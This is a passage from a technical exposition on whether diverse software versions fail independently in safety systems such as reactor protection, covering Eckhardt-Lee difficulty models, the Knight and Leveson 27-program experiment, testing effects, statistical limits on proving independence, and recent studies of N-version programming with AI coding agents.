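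They also doubt that anyone can make practical use of negative covariance. If an assessor could justify assuming it, the product of the two pfds would be a cautious estimate, but they see no way to justify it in a real application at present. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but the experiment used deliberately planted errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived.

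### When are failures independent?

In these models, two conditions together make the average pair fail independently. First, on any given demand, one system's failure must not change the chance that the other fails, which rules out shared components and mistakes passed between teams. Second, the covariance of the difficulty functions must be zero. This could happen by chance, if demands that are hard for both systems were exactly balanced by demands that are hard for only one, but the only structural reason is that all demands are equally hard for at least one of the systems.

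Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) point out in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that two channels fail independently if all demands are equally difficult for just one channel, however much difficulty varies for the other. For example, a guard whose only weakness was a relay that stuck on one demand in a thousand, regardless of the type of demand, would miss one in a thousand of the primary's failures. Independence therefore requires the guard's failures to be spread evenly across types of demand, but they need not be rare.

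A near miss is still useful. If the guard's difficulty varies only a little, then:

mean P(A and B fail) ≤ pfdA × (the highest value of θB)

Given that the primary has failed, the guard's probability of failing too cannot exceed its probability of failing on the type of demand it handles worst. If that probability is ten times the guard's pfd, the probability that both fail is at most ten times the product of their pfds. It reaches this limit when all the primary's failures occur on that type of demand.

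Bishop and colleagues apply this reasoning to a reactor with software in one protection channel and only hardware in the other. They could divide the demands on the hardware channel into fewer than 20 types according to the equipment that had to work, and engineers had already estimated a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for each type. The channel was more likely to fail on types that needed more equipment, so difficulty varied between demands even without software. The calculation assumes that difficulty does not vary within a type. If it does, the stated worst case is too optimistic.

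For software, the limit will often be useless, because there may be demands on which almost every program fails. Dividing the demands more finely doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and colleagues show that two systems can fail independently within every class of demands and still fail dependently overall, because some classes are harder than others for both systems.

### Do separate teams, languages and sensors help?

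Keeping teams apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes. But Eckhardt and Lee already assume perfect separation, so separating teams further cannot remove the dependence they describe.

Separate teams can still bring a large benefit. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider a list of possible faults. Fault i has a probability pᵢ of remaining in a finished program, and a probability qᵢ that a random demand triggers it. If the faults affect separate sets of demands, a single program has a mean pfd of Σ pᵢqᵢ. Two programs from separate teams both contain fault i with probability pᵢ², so the mean pfd of the pair is Σ pᵢ²qᵢ. Replacing one of the two factors pᵢ with the largest of them, p_max, gives:

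mean pfd of the pair ≤ p_max × mean pfd of one program

If even the most likely fault remains in only one program in ten, the pair is on average at least ten times better than a single program. This result does not assume that the two programs fail independently, but it does require a believable value for p_max, the probability that the most likely fault remains in a program. Popov and Strigini explain why assessors might underestimate p_max. The faults assessors remember may be those that are easy to find rather than those that tend to survive. Several different faults may also cause failures on the same demands, and the chance that at least one of them is present is higher than the chance of any single one.

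A fault in a shared **specification** reaches every program that follows it correctly. For such a fault p_max is 1, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Different specifications can help if the teams make different mistakes in them, but the teams may still start from the same engineering requirements. Separation can make errors in those requirements harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against such errors. Airbus did use diverse software on its A320, and forced the diversity.

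Using different programming languages can make coding slips less likely to coincide. It offers less protection against misunderstanding the reactor, since teams can write the same misunderstanding into any language. Ideally, managers would choose two methods that were equally good on average but strong on different classes of demand. Littlewood and colleagues object that engineers seldom know which classes of demand a method handles well. They may know which mistakes it prevents, but not how often those mistakes would cause failures in operation. A manager who knows how diverse two languages are, and how diverse two ways of testing are, still can't tell from this which combinations of language and testing are the most diverse.

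Separate sensors of the same kind protect against a broken sensor, but they give both systems nearly the same readings of a demand. Small differences in those readings can prevent failures from some software faults but have almost no effect on others. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. The arrangement tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many of them required a specific internal state that did not occur on both machines at once. In an experiment by Ammann and Knight, programs received a slightly altered version of a demand on which they had failed. The chance that they failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

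Measuring different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, is a stronger step. Engineers call this functional diversity when the systems differ as far as possible in their inputs, principles of action and technology. It gives good reason to expect fewer shared failures of sensors and actuators, but Littlewood and colleagues argue that this reason does not extend to design faults in the software that processes the readings. Both systems must still respond to the same event in the same reactor, and an unusual sequence of events could be hard to recognise from either quantity. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat functional diversity as a special kind of forced diversity, and require positive evidence for any claim that the correlation between failures is low.

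The same reasoning applies to training data, with a training run in place of a programming team. Two networks trained on separate samples from one collection are like two draws from the same process. A situation that is rare in the collection will probably be rare in both samples, so both networks may handle it badly. Data from a different source changes the process and may lower the covariance, but it will help less with situations that are rare in every source.

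### Testing can make two systems more alike

Developers usually test and correct both systems before installing them. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine how this affects the pair's reliability. They assume at first that testers recognise every failure they trigger and that programmers fix the fault behind it without adding a new one.

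If each system gets its own, independently chosen set of tests, the two still fail independently on any fixed demand, and the earlier formulas apply to the corrected systems. With a common set of tests, this is no longer true. Let ξ(x, t) be the chance that a program still fails on demand x after testing with the set t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the sets that testers might have chosen. For two programs from the same process:

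P(both fail on x, after the same tests) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

The variance here is over the random choice of test set, T. With separate tests, only ζ(x)² remains. A common test set that misses a kind of fault misses it in both systems.

In the example where 1% of demands are hard and each system fails on 1% of those, suppose that half of the possible test sets expose all the faults behind these failures and the other half expose none. Testing then halves each system's mean pfd, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, whether the tests are separate or common. With separate tests, the faults survive in both systems a quarter of the time, so the pair's mean pfd falls by a factor of four, from 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With common tests, they survive in both half the time, so it falls only by a factor of two, to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

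According to Popov and Littlewood, whether each system should have its own tests depends partly on what testing costs. If tests are expensive to design but cheap to run, engineers can run both sets on both systems. In this example, that leaves the pair's pfd at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and halves each system's pfd again. If running the tests is the main expense, separate sets are the better choice. For systems from two different processes, a common test set could in theory produce a more reliable pair than separate sets, but Popov and Littlewood do not know under what conditions.

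In back-to-back testing, testers give both systems the same demands and investigate whenever the outputs differ, so they don't need to know the right answer in advance. But they will not notice a demand on which both systems give the same wrong answer. In the worst case that Popov and Littlewood consider, all shared failures are of this kind, so the testing makes each system more reliable but not the pair.

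In the same example, a hundred million demands would include 10,000 that the primary misses and 10,000 that the guard misses, with 100 that both miss. Exhaustive back-to-back testing could eliminate the 9,900 failures that each system has alone, but none of the 100 that they share. Each system's pfd would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, but the pair's pfd would stay at 10⁻⁶. The conditional miss probability would rise from 1% to 100%, so the guard would no longer add any protection. This worst case is realistic for a primary and a guard that only decide whether to shut a reactor down, because whenever both miss a demand, they give the same output, which is not to shut down.

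Communication during development can have a similar effect. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification, the project managers may send a clarification to every team. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating the clarification as a common test that affects a small part of the demand space. A correct clarification removes the same faults from both systems, while a wrong one makes both fail on every demand it affects.

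### Averages and the pair in hand

These models describe averages over all the pairs that a process could produce, and a particular pair can be far from the average. In the population of four programs, the mean joint pfd was 0.0037. Two teams working independently could write programs 2 and 3, which fail on exactly the same demands. Their joint pfd is 0.0085, the same as either program's alone, so the second program adds nothing. Working just as independently, the teams could instead write programs 3 and 4, which never fail on the same demand and so have a joint pfd of zero.

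An assessor who knew the complete difficulty function still could not work out how widely the joint pfd varies between pairs. In the earlier example, 1% of demands are hard, with θ(x) = 0.01 on each. Every program might fail on its own random subset of the hard demands, in which case nearly every pair would have a joint pfd close to 10⁻⁶. Alternatively, 99 teams in a hundred might write a perfect program, while the hundredth makes a mistake that causes its program to fail on all the hard demands. Then 9,999 pairs in 10,000 would never fail together, and the remaining pair would fail together on 1% of all demands. The difficulty function and the mean joint pfd are the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which one applied.

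The mean can also understate the benefit of a second system. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding one only halves the mean probability of failure on demand (pfd), from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the pfd that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This could happen if good programs all shared the same few faults while the additional faults of bad programs were scattered. The second system would then mainly protect against an unusually bad first one.

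An assessor also cannot infer from one pair of programs what process produced them. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs with no failures in common could still come from a population in which failures are independent on average, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. Estimating θ(x) for a single demand would take many programs written separately to the same specification. Experimenters have sometimes had that many, but an assessor of a real protection system usually has two.

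## What happened when separately written programs were tested together?

In the early 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which N teams separately write the same program, all N versions run on every input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The calculations in its favour assumed that the versions would fail independently. Several experimenters had found the same faults in more than one version, but Knight and Leveson (1986) were the first to set out to test the assumption itself. They compared 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

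### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether they come from a threat that calls for launching an interceptor. It decides by checking fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students wrote in Pascal, chose their own methods and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

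Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set of cases for each program, to avoid the effect of common tests that Popov and Littlewood later analysed. They ran the programs that passed on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so if such events came every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

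The programs were good. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 inputs (a pfd of 7 × 10⁻⁴), and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such coincidences, give or take about 11. The excess is about a hundred times that chance variation, so they rejected independence for these programs.

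### From voting to guarding

A majority vote among three programs fails when any two of them fail, even if the third is right, because the third cannot act alone as a guard can. If each program has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and they fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is three times the figure for a one-out-of-two pair, because any of three pairs can fail together.

The guard has this advantage only where the system can take a safe action, such as dropping the control rods, whenever either member triggers it. If the output is a number with no safe value, a disagreement between two programs shows only that at least one is wrong. A guard that can act alone can also raise a false alarm, whereas in a group of three programs, two can outvote a mistaken one.

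We can still learn about pairs from experiments on voting. For a given collection of programs, let V be the average probability that a vote among three fails, J the average probability that two programs fail together, and T the average probability that three do. Then:

V = 3J − 2T

The last term is there because an input that defeats all three programs appears in each of the three pairs but causes only one failure of the vote. T cannot be less than zero or greater than J, so:

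V/3 ≤ J ≤ V

The pfd of an average one-out-of-two pair therefore lies between a third of the vote's pfd and the whole of it.

The published counts for the 27 programs give the exact rate at which an average pair failed together. If k programs fail on an input, k(k − 1)/2 pairs fail together, so each input on which eight programs failed counts as 28 joint failures. The total is 4,550 joint failures across 351 pairs, or about 13 per million inputs for an average pair. A single program averaged 702 failures per million, so adding a second program cut the failure rate by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have had about 0.36 joint failures per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,900 compared with a single program.

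An average pair of programs was thus about 36 times more likely to fail together than if failures were independent, although the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed was only ten times what independence would predict. The two ratios differ because failures were concentrated on a few inputs, where three, four or more programs failed at once. For someone adding one guard to one primary, the relevant ratio is 36.

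Pairs with one program from each university failed together modestly less often than pairs from a single university, on 10.9 inputs per million compared with 14.7. If the programs had failed independently, the two rates would have been nearly the same.

These averages hide very large differences between pairs. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together, though 72 of those 126 included a program that never failed at all. At the other extreme, for three of the six Virginia programs that ever failed, some Irvine program failed on every one of the same inputs. Suppose that program 8, which failed on 323 inputs, is the primary. The table compares four Irvine programs as its guard:

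| Guard | Inputs on which the guard failed | Failures shared with program 8 | Conditional miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 25 | 97 | 94 | 29% |
| Program 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% |
| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 11% |

Program 22 failed more often than any of the other 26 programs, and about a hundred times as often as program 25. Yet it would have been a better guard for this primary than program 20, which would have caught none of the primary's failures. Nobody could have picked the better guard from the individual failure rates, even after a million tests.

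These calculations treat every failure as a missed demand. The experiment also counted a program as failing if it got the launch decision right but an intermediate result wrong. The absolute figures are therefore too high for a guard that only has to make the right decision, and the published counts do not show how the ratios would change.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. About half involved two or more programs, and the experimenters thought none came from an ambiguity or omission in the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment.

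Programs that contained the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision of a computer. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero at one of the points, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

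Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the coincident failures to their causes. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent mistakes. In others the mistakes looked different but the programs failed on the same inputs, because some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Comparing the faults in two programs can therefore mislead the assessor of a guard, since programs with the same fault may rarely fail together and programs with different faults may often do so. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor changes in the way the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of the coincident failures.

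### The dispute over the experiment

Proponents of N-version programming objected strongly, above all Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that students had written the programs through a casual process, that 200 test cases were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diversity. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented the work.

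They defended the programs' quality by pointing to failure rates lower than any their critics had published. The acceptance test was meant only to make sure that each program was fit for the experiment, not to replace the programmers' own testing. It was a weak test. A program with the average pfd would pass 200 random cases 87% of the time, and even the worst of the 27 had about a 14% chance of passing. But a stricter test would not obviously make the programs' failures less dependent. In a study with eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind the correlated failures. People who design tests may overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

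The complaint about students applies to every university experiment of the period, including the critics' own. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and that programmer's failures were correlated with those of a student who had none. One case proves little, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that professionals might produce different results. But they saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures from professionals, since students might well make more random errors.

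The critics also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The experimenters removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical, which the critics took as evidence against the earlier result. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, for the reason the angle comparisons illustrate, and that they could find no sign that anyone had tested the six programs for independent failure. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ than the six-page specification of the radar program did.

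The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the assumption failed for their 27 programs, and wrote that the result "may or may not extend to other programs". Their experiment was still limited to a small problem and a single specification, and only further experiments could address those limits. NASA organised one with four universities, using a development process close to the one at UCLA, and that group also rejected independence.

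### Gains without independence

*An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes the NASA experiment. Sixty programmers developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace application, and the experimenters ran each version on about 900,000 inputs. They also simulated sensor failures, which gave results for six states of the program's environment.

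Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used these data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* to compare a single program with a vote among three. Depending on the state, the vote's average pfd was 2 to 64 times lower than a single program's. In the state with the smallest gain, a single program had an average pfd of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the vote 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. By the inequality above, the average pfd of a one-out-of-two pair would have been 2 to 6 times lower than a single program's in that state, and 64 to 192 times lower in the state with the largest gain. Adding a second program lowered the average pfd in every state, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on which sensors were working.

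In 1997 Les Hatton compared three programs of ordinary quality, combined by voting, with one very good program that costs as much as all three. According to Littlewood and colleagues, he argued that the three programs would probably be the better buy, even though their failures were dependent, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose. His argument holds only if the gain from voting increases as the programs improve. If the gain shrinks, a developer of very reliable software may do better to spend the money on one version.

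Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the 27 programs from 1986. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs one at a time and recalculated the averages:

| Worst programs removed | Pfd of a single program | Pfd of a vote among three | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 times |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 times |
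| 9 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47 times |
| 15 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 92 times |

Removing the best programs instead lowered the gain to a factor of about 8, before it rose again when only a few programs remained. Littlewood and colleagues read these results as support for Hatton. The support is rough, because the gain first fell from 19 to 7 as the worst programs were removed, and the last rows depend on a handful of programs with few failures.

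In the NASA data, by contrast, voting helped most where single programs failed most. The gains were 12 and 64 times in the two states where single programs had pfds of about 3% and 0.6%, and 5 times or less in the other four, where the pfds were below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to study the effect of quality. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence could rise or fall as programs improve, and they doubt that anyone could predict which will happen in a particular project.

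When programs are very poor, voting among them gains little even if their failures are close to independent. In an earlier UCLA experiment, which Knight and Leveson include in their reply, 18 programs failed on average on 27% of the inputs, and votes among three failed on 20%. If three programs had each failed independently on 27% of the inputs, their vote would have failed on about 18%, so the actual failures were not far from independent in their effect on the vote. The inputs may have been unusually difficult, so the comparison between these rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

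Twenty or thirty programs are too few to measure how difficulty varies from one input to the next. If one programmer in a thousand mishandles an input, an experiment with 27 programs will usually show no failure on it. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) studied 36,123 programs written to one specification, which people around the world had submitted to an automatically marked online programming contest. Among that many programs, about 36 would fail on such an input. They analysed the programs using the framework of Eckhardt and Lee and its extension to two processes. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used the contest's whole archive of more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 specifications to test assumptions about diversity on more than one problem. Contest entries are short,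 and their authors can try again after a wrong answer, so the programs differ in important ways from the software of a protection system.

Systems in service provide much weaker evidence. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues noted that several safety-critical systems, including those on Airbus aircraft and railways, used diverse software and that nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in them. The diverse versions had sometimes disagreed, which may mean that diversity prevented a failure, but a disagreement can also come from a temporary hardware fault or from slight differences between two correct programs. Littlewood and colleagues thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had contributed to safety, though they could not say how much.

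### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Only a few industries used N-version programming because writing a program several times was expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a description in ordinary language, have made extra versions cheap. Two groups have examined whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They combined five agent systems with 23 language models and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in total. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case test and were then run on a million random inputs. The agents wrote better programs than the students had. Twenty-seven never failed, and the average was 387 failures. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs.

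Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. The excess among the students' programs was tenfold. For anyone choosing a guard, the 3.7 ratio understates the problem, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. The published totals exactly match a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on ten more. On this pattern, an average pair fails together on 57 inputs per million, more than 500 times the figure expected under independence.

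Here are the two experiments side by side, in average failures per million inputs:

| | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 agent programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority vote among three | 37 | 131 |
| One-out-of-two pair | 13 | 57 |
| One-out-of-two pair if failures were independent | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Improvement from the second member of the pair | 54 times | 7 times |

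A single agent-written program failed about half as often as a student's, but a pair of agent-written programs failed together about four times as often as a pair of student programs. In a particular pair, the guard would catch either nearly all of the primary's failures or almost none. For example, if the primary is one of the programs whose only failures were those 419, 17 of the other 47 programs would miss all of those failures as its guard, and the remaining 30 would catch them all.

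Most of these shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Varying the language or the agent system did not reliably prevent the mistake. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 pairs written in different languages and in 87 pairs from different agent systems. The choice of agent did matter, since no program from OpenAI's Codex, one of the five systems, failed. But Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination, and another run could have turned out differently.

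Ron and colleagues still consider their study the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting cut the average number of failures to a third, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But much of the drop in the average came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173, not far above the average of 131 with voting. Voting protected poorly against a mistake that more than a third of the programs shared.

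*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about thirty tests per problem. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 72%.

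The main measure is the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain that independent failures would have brought. A solution counts as reliable if it passes every test for its problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five, giving fractions of 0.43 and 0.44. When all the solutions came from the same model, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The best combination of two models reached 0.59 with three solutions and 0.69 with five.

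The figure of 0.44 cannot be converted into how often two of these solutions fail together. Nogueira and colleagues selected problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and the same tendency to fail together could give a different fraction on other problems. They also calculate the gain under independence as if every test were equally hard, and warn that variation in difficulty could account for part of the shortfall. This does not make the measure defective for judging a guard, because varying difficulty is itself a source of dependence.

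Manual inspection of about 650 faulty solutions again showed that faults and failures correspond only loosely. For one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using a grid's overall dimensions when they needed its layout. Two programs with this mistake could appear diverse in one set of tests and fail together in the next.

No combination of models beat the best single one. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97 with voting, while one of the two alone reached 0.98. This result does not carry over to a guard that can act alone, because weak programs that could outvote a strong one cannot stop it from dropping the control rods. In the 1986 experiment, a vote among programs 8, 20 and one of the six that never failed would have gone wrong on 323 inputs. A one-out-of-two pair containing that failure-free program would have missed none.

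Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models differed more from one model to another, but that several solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs. The results suggest getting a second program from a different model rather than from a different prompt. The study did not include the largest models then available. It also gives no counts of joint failures, which are needed to calculate the pfd of a one-out-of-two pair, and most contest problems have no safe answer that such a pair could fall back on.

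The paired programs in these experiments all did the same job, from the same specification and with the same inputs. A guard often has a simpler job and its own sensors, so it might share fewer failures with its primary than two students' programs did with each other. It might also share more, if both depend on the same mistaken idea of what can happen in the reactor. The measured improvements, from about 7 to 54 times for an average pair, therefore cannot be used as estimates for a guard whose job or inputs differ from its primary's.

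## Can independence be shown for one particular pair of systems?

Evidence of how often the two systems on a particular reactor fail together has to come from that pair, not from failure counts for students' programs. The most direct way to get it is to run both systems on demands drawn at random from operation and count the failures. The more demands the testers can run, the smaller the pfd they can establish.

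### How many tests does a claim need?

If a system's pfd is p, it handles one random demand with probability 1 − p, and n separate ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose testers run n demands and see no failure. They can rule out a pfd of p or worse with 95% confidence if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

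The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Pfd to support | Failure-free demands needed | Time at one demand a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 9.5 years |

The rule of thumb that ten thousand failure-free demands support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ is more lenient and gives only 63% confidence. Failures during the test raise the number of demands needed, to about 4.7/p if testers allow for one failure, or 47,000 for a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

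Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether other evidence could make up for missing tests. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

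The numbers a and b describe the prior belief. For an assessor who starts in complete ignorance, the formula reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives the even odds in the rule of thumb. An assessor who ends a thousand-hour test believing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

Such a strong prior belief needs grounds of its own, and a developer's good record provides less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it before, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes there is still a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to dependence. A developer whose earlier pairs seldom failed together cannot be almost certain of repeating this with the next pair. Combining a good record with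 a long test supports a somewhat stronger claim than either does alone, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement. (Evidence that a system contains no faults at all is a different matter, and requires an examination of its design.)

Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. A thousand computers running one demand a second each would get through 300 million in three and a half days. The remaining doubt is whether the test harness presents the right demands and whether the oracle correctly judges each response. Suppose the harness wrongly simulates a kind of demand that makes up one in a million of the total. A pair that would fail on every such demand in the real plant has a pfd of at least 10⁻⁶, yet it could pass all 300 million tests. Requirements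 have meanwhile become stricter, from a pfd of 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for that of the proposed UK EPR reactor.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Multiplication seems to offer a way out. If the two systems fail independently, two tests of 30,000 demands can replace one of 300 million. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered whether an experiment could justify the assumption. They adapted their argument from the statistician D. R. Miller and presented it for three programs with a majority vote. For a one-out-of-two pair it is shorter. The joint probability is:

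P(A and B fail) = P(A)P(B) + [P(A and B fail) − P(A)P(B)]

Independence means that the term in square brackets is zero. To claim a pfd of about 10⁻⁸ for the pair, testers would have to show that this term is no larger than about 10⁻⁸. But the term contains the joint probability, so measuring it that precisely takes as many tests as measuring the pair's pfd directly, and multiplying the two systems' pfds saves no testing.

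Butler and Finelli give an example of how testers could wrongly conclude that two programs fail independently. Each program fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, so independence would imply a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the actual joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of joint failures in a hundred years of testing is 0.09, and there is a 91–92% chance of seeing none. Testers might well take the absence of joint failures as proof of independence, and their estimate of the joint failure rate would then be a thousand times too low.

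An experiment can therefore refute independence if the dependence is strong enough to show up, as it was among the 27 student programs, but it cannot confirm independence for systems that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue that replacing independence with a more refined model of coincident failure doesn't help, because showing that the model holds for very reliable systems would mean testing many sets of programs for over 100,000 years each.

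Butler and Finelli's conclusion is limited to what they call ultrareliability, meaning failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They accept that experiments can confirm or contradict independence among less reliable systems, but applying the result to ultrareliable ones would be extrapolation.

### Separate tests and joint tests

Testing each system alone can at best establish the two pfds, which barely constrain the chance that both systems fail on the same demand. The failures observed in separate tests would not determine that chance either, because the guard would not have been tested on the demands that the primary failed on.

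Testers therefore have to give both systems the same demands. Even then, a test long enough to establish each system's pfd reveals little about the pair's. The table assumes that both systems have a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴:

| Share of the primary's failures that the guard misses | Pfd of the pair | Chance of no joint failure in 30,000 demands | Chance of no joint failure in a million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
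| 1 in 10,000 (independence) | 10⁻⁸ | 99.97% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 97% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22% | practically zero |

After 30,000 demands without a joint failure, the testers could not even rule out a guard that misses half of what the primary misses. After a million such demands, they could rule out the cases in the last two rows but still could not tell the first two apart.

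### Running the guard on recorded failures

Only the demands that the primary misses matter to the pair, so engineers with a record of the primary's failures can replay just those demands to the guard. The fraction that the guard misses directly estimates the conditional miss probability, m.

Suppose the guard catches 90 of 100 recorded failures and misses ten. The best estimate of m is 10%, but a somewhat worse guard could have done as well by luck. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of m at which a guard would have only a 5% chance of missing ten or fewer:

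Σ C(100, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to 10

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures out of 100. Solving gives m ≈ 0.164, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the guard cuts missed demands at least sixfold. If the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴, the pair's is then at most 1.64 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers can state this factor without assuming that the two systems fail independently.

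If a guard caught all 100 failures, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3%, which would show an improvement by a factor of about 33. Showing a factor of 100 would take 300 recorded failures without a miss. Showing the factor of 10,000 that independence implies would take about 30,000, and a primary with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would need 300 million demands to fail that many times. Testing the pair directly would take the same number of demands, so Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to tests on recorded failures.

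The method also works best for primaries that fail often. A primary with a pfd of 10⁻² fails about a hundred times in ten thousand demands, whereas a good protection system may never fail in its lifetime. Popov and Strigini observe that the versions in real diverse systems usually fail too rarely for anyone to estimate the gain from diversity precisely.

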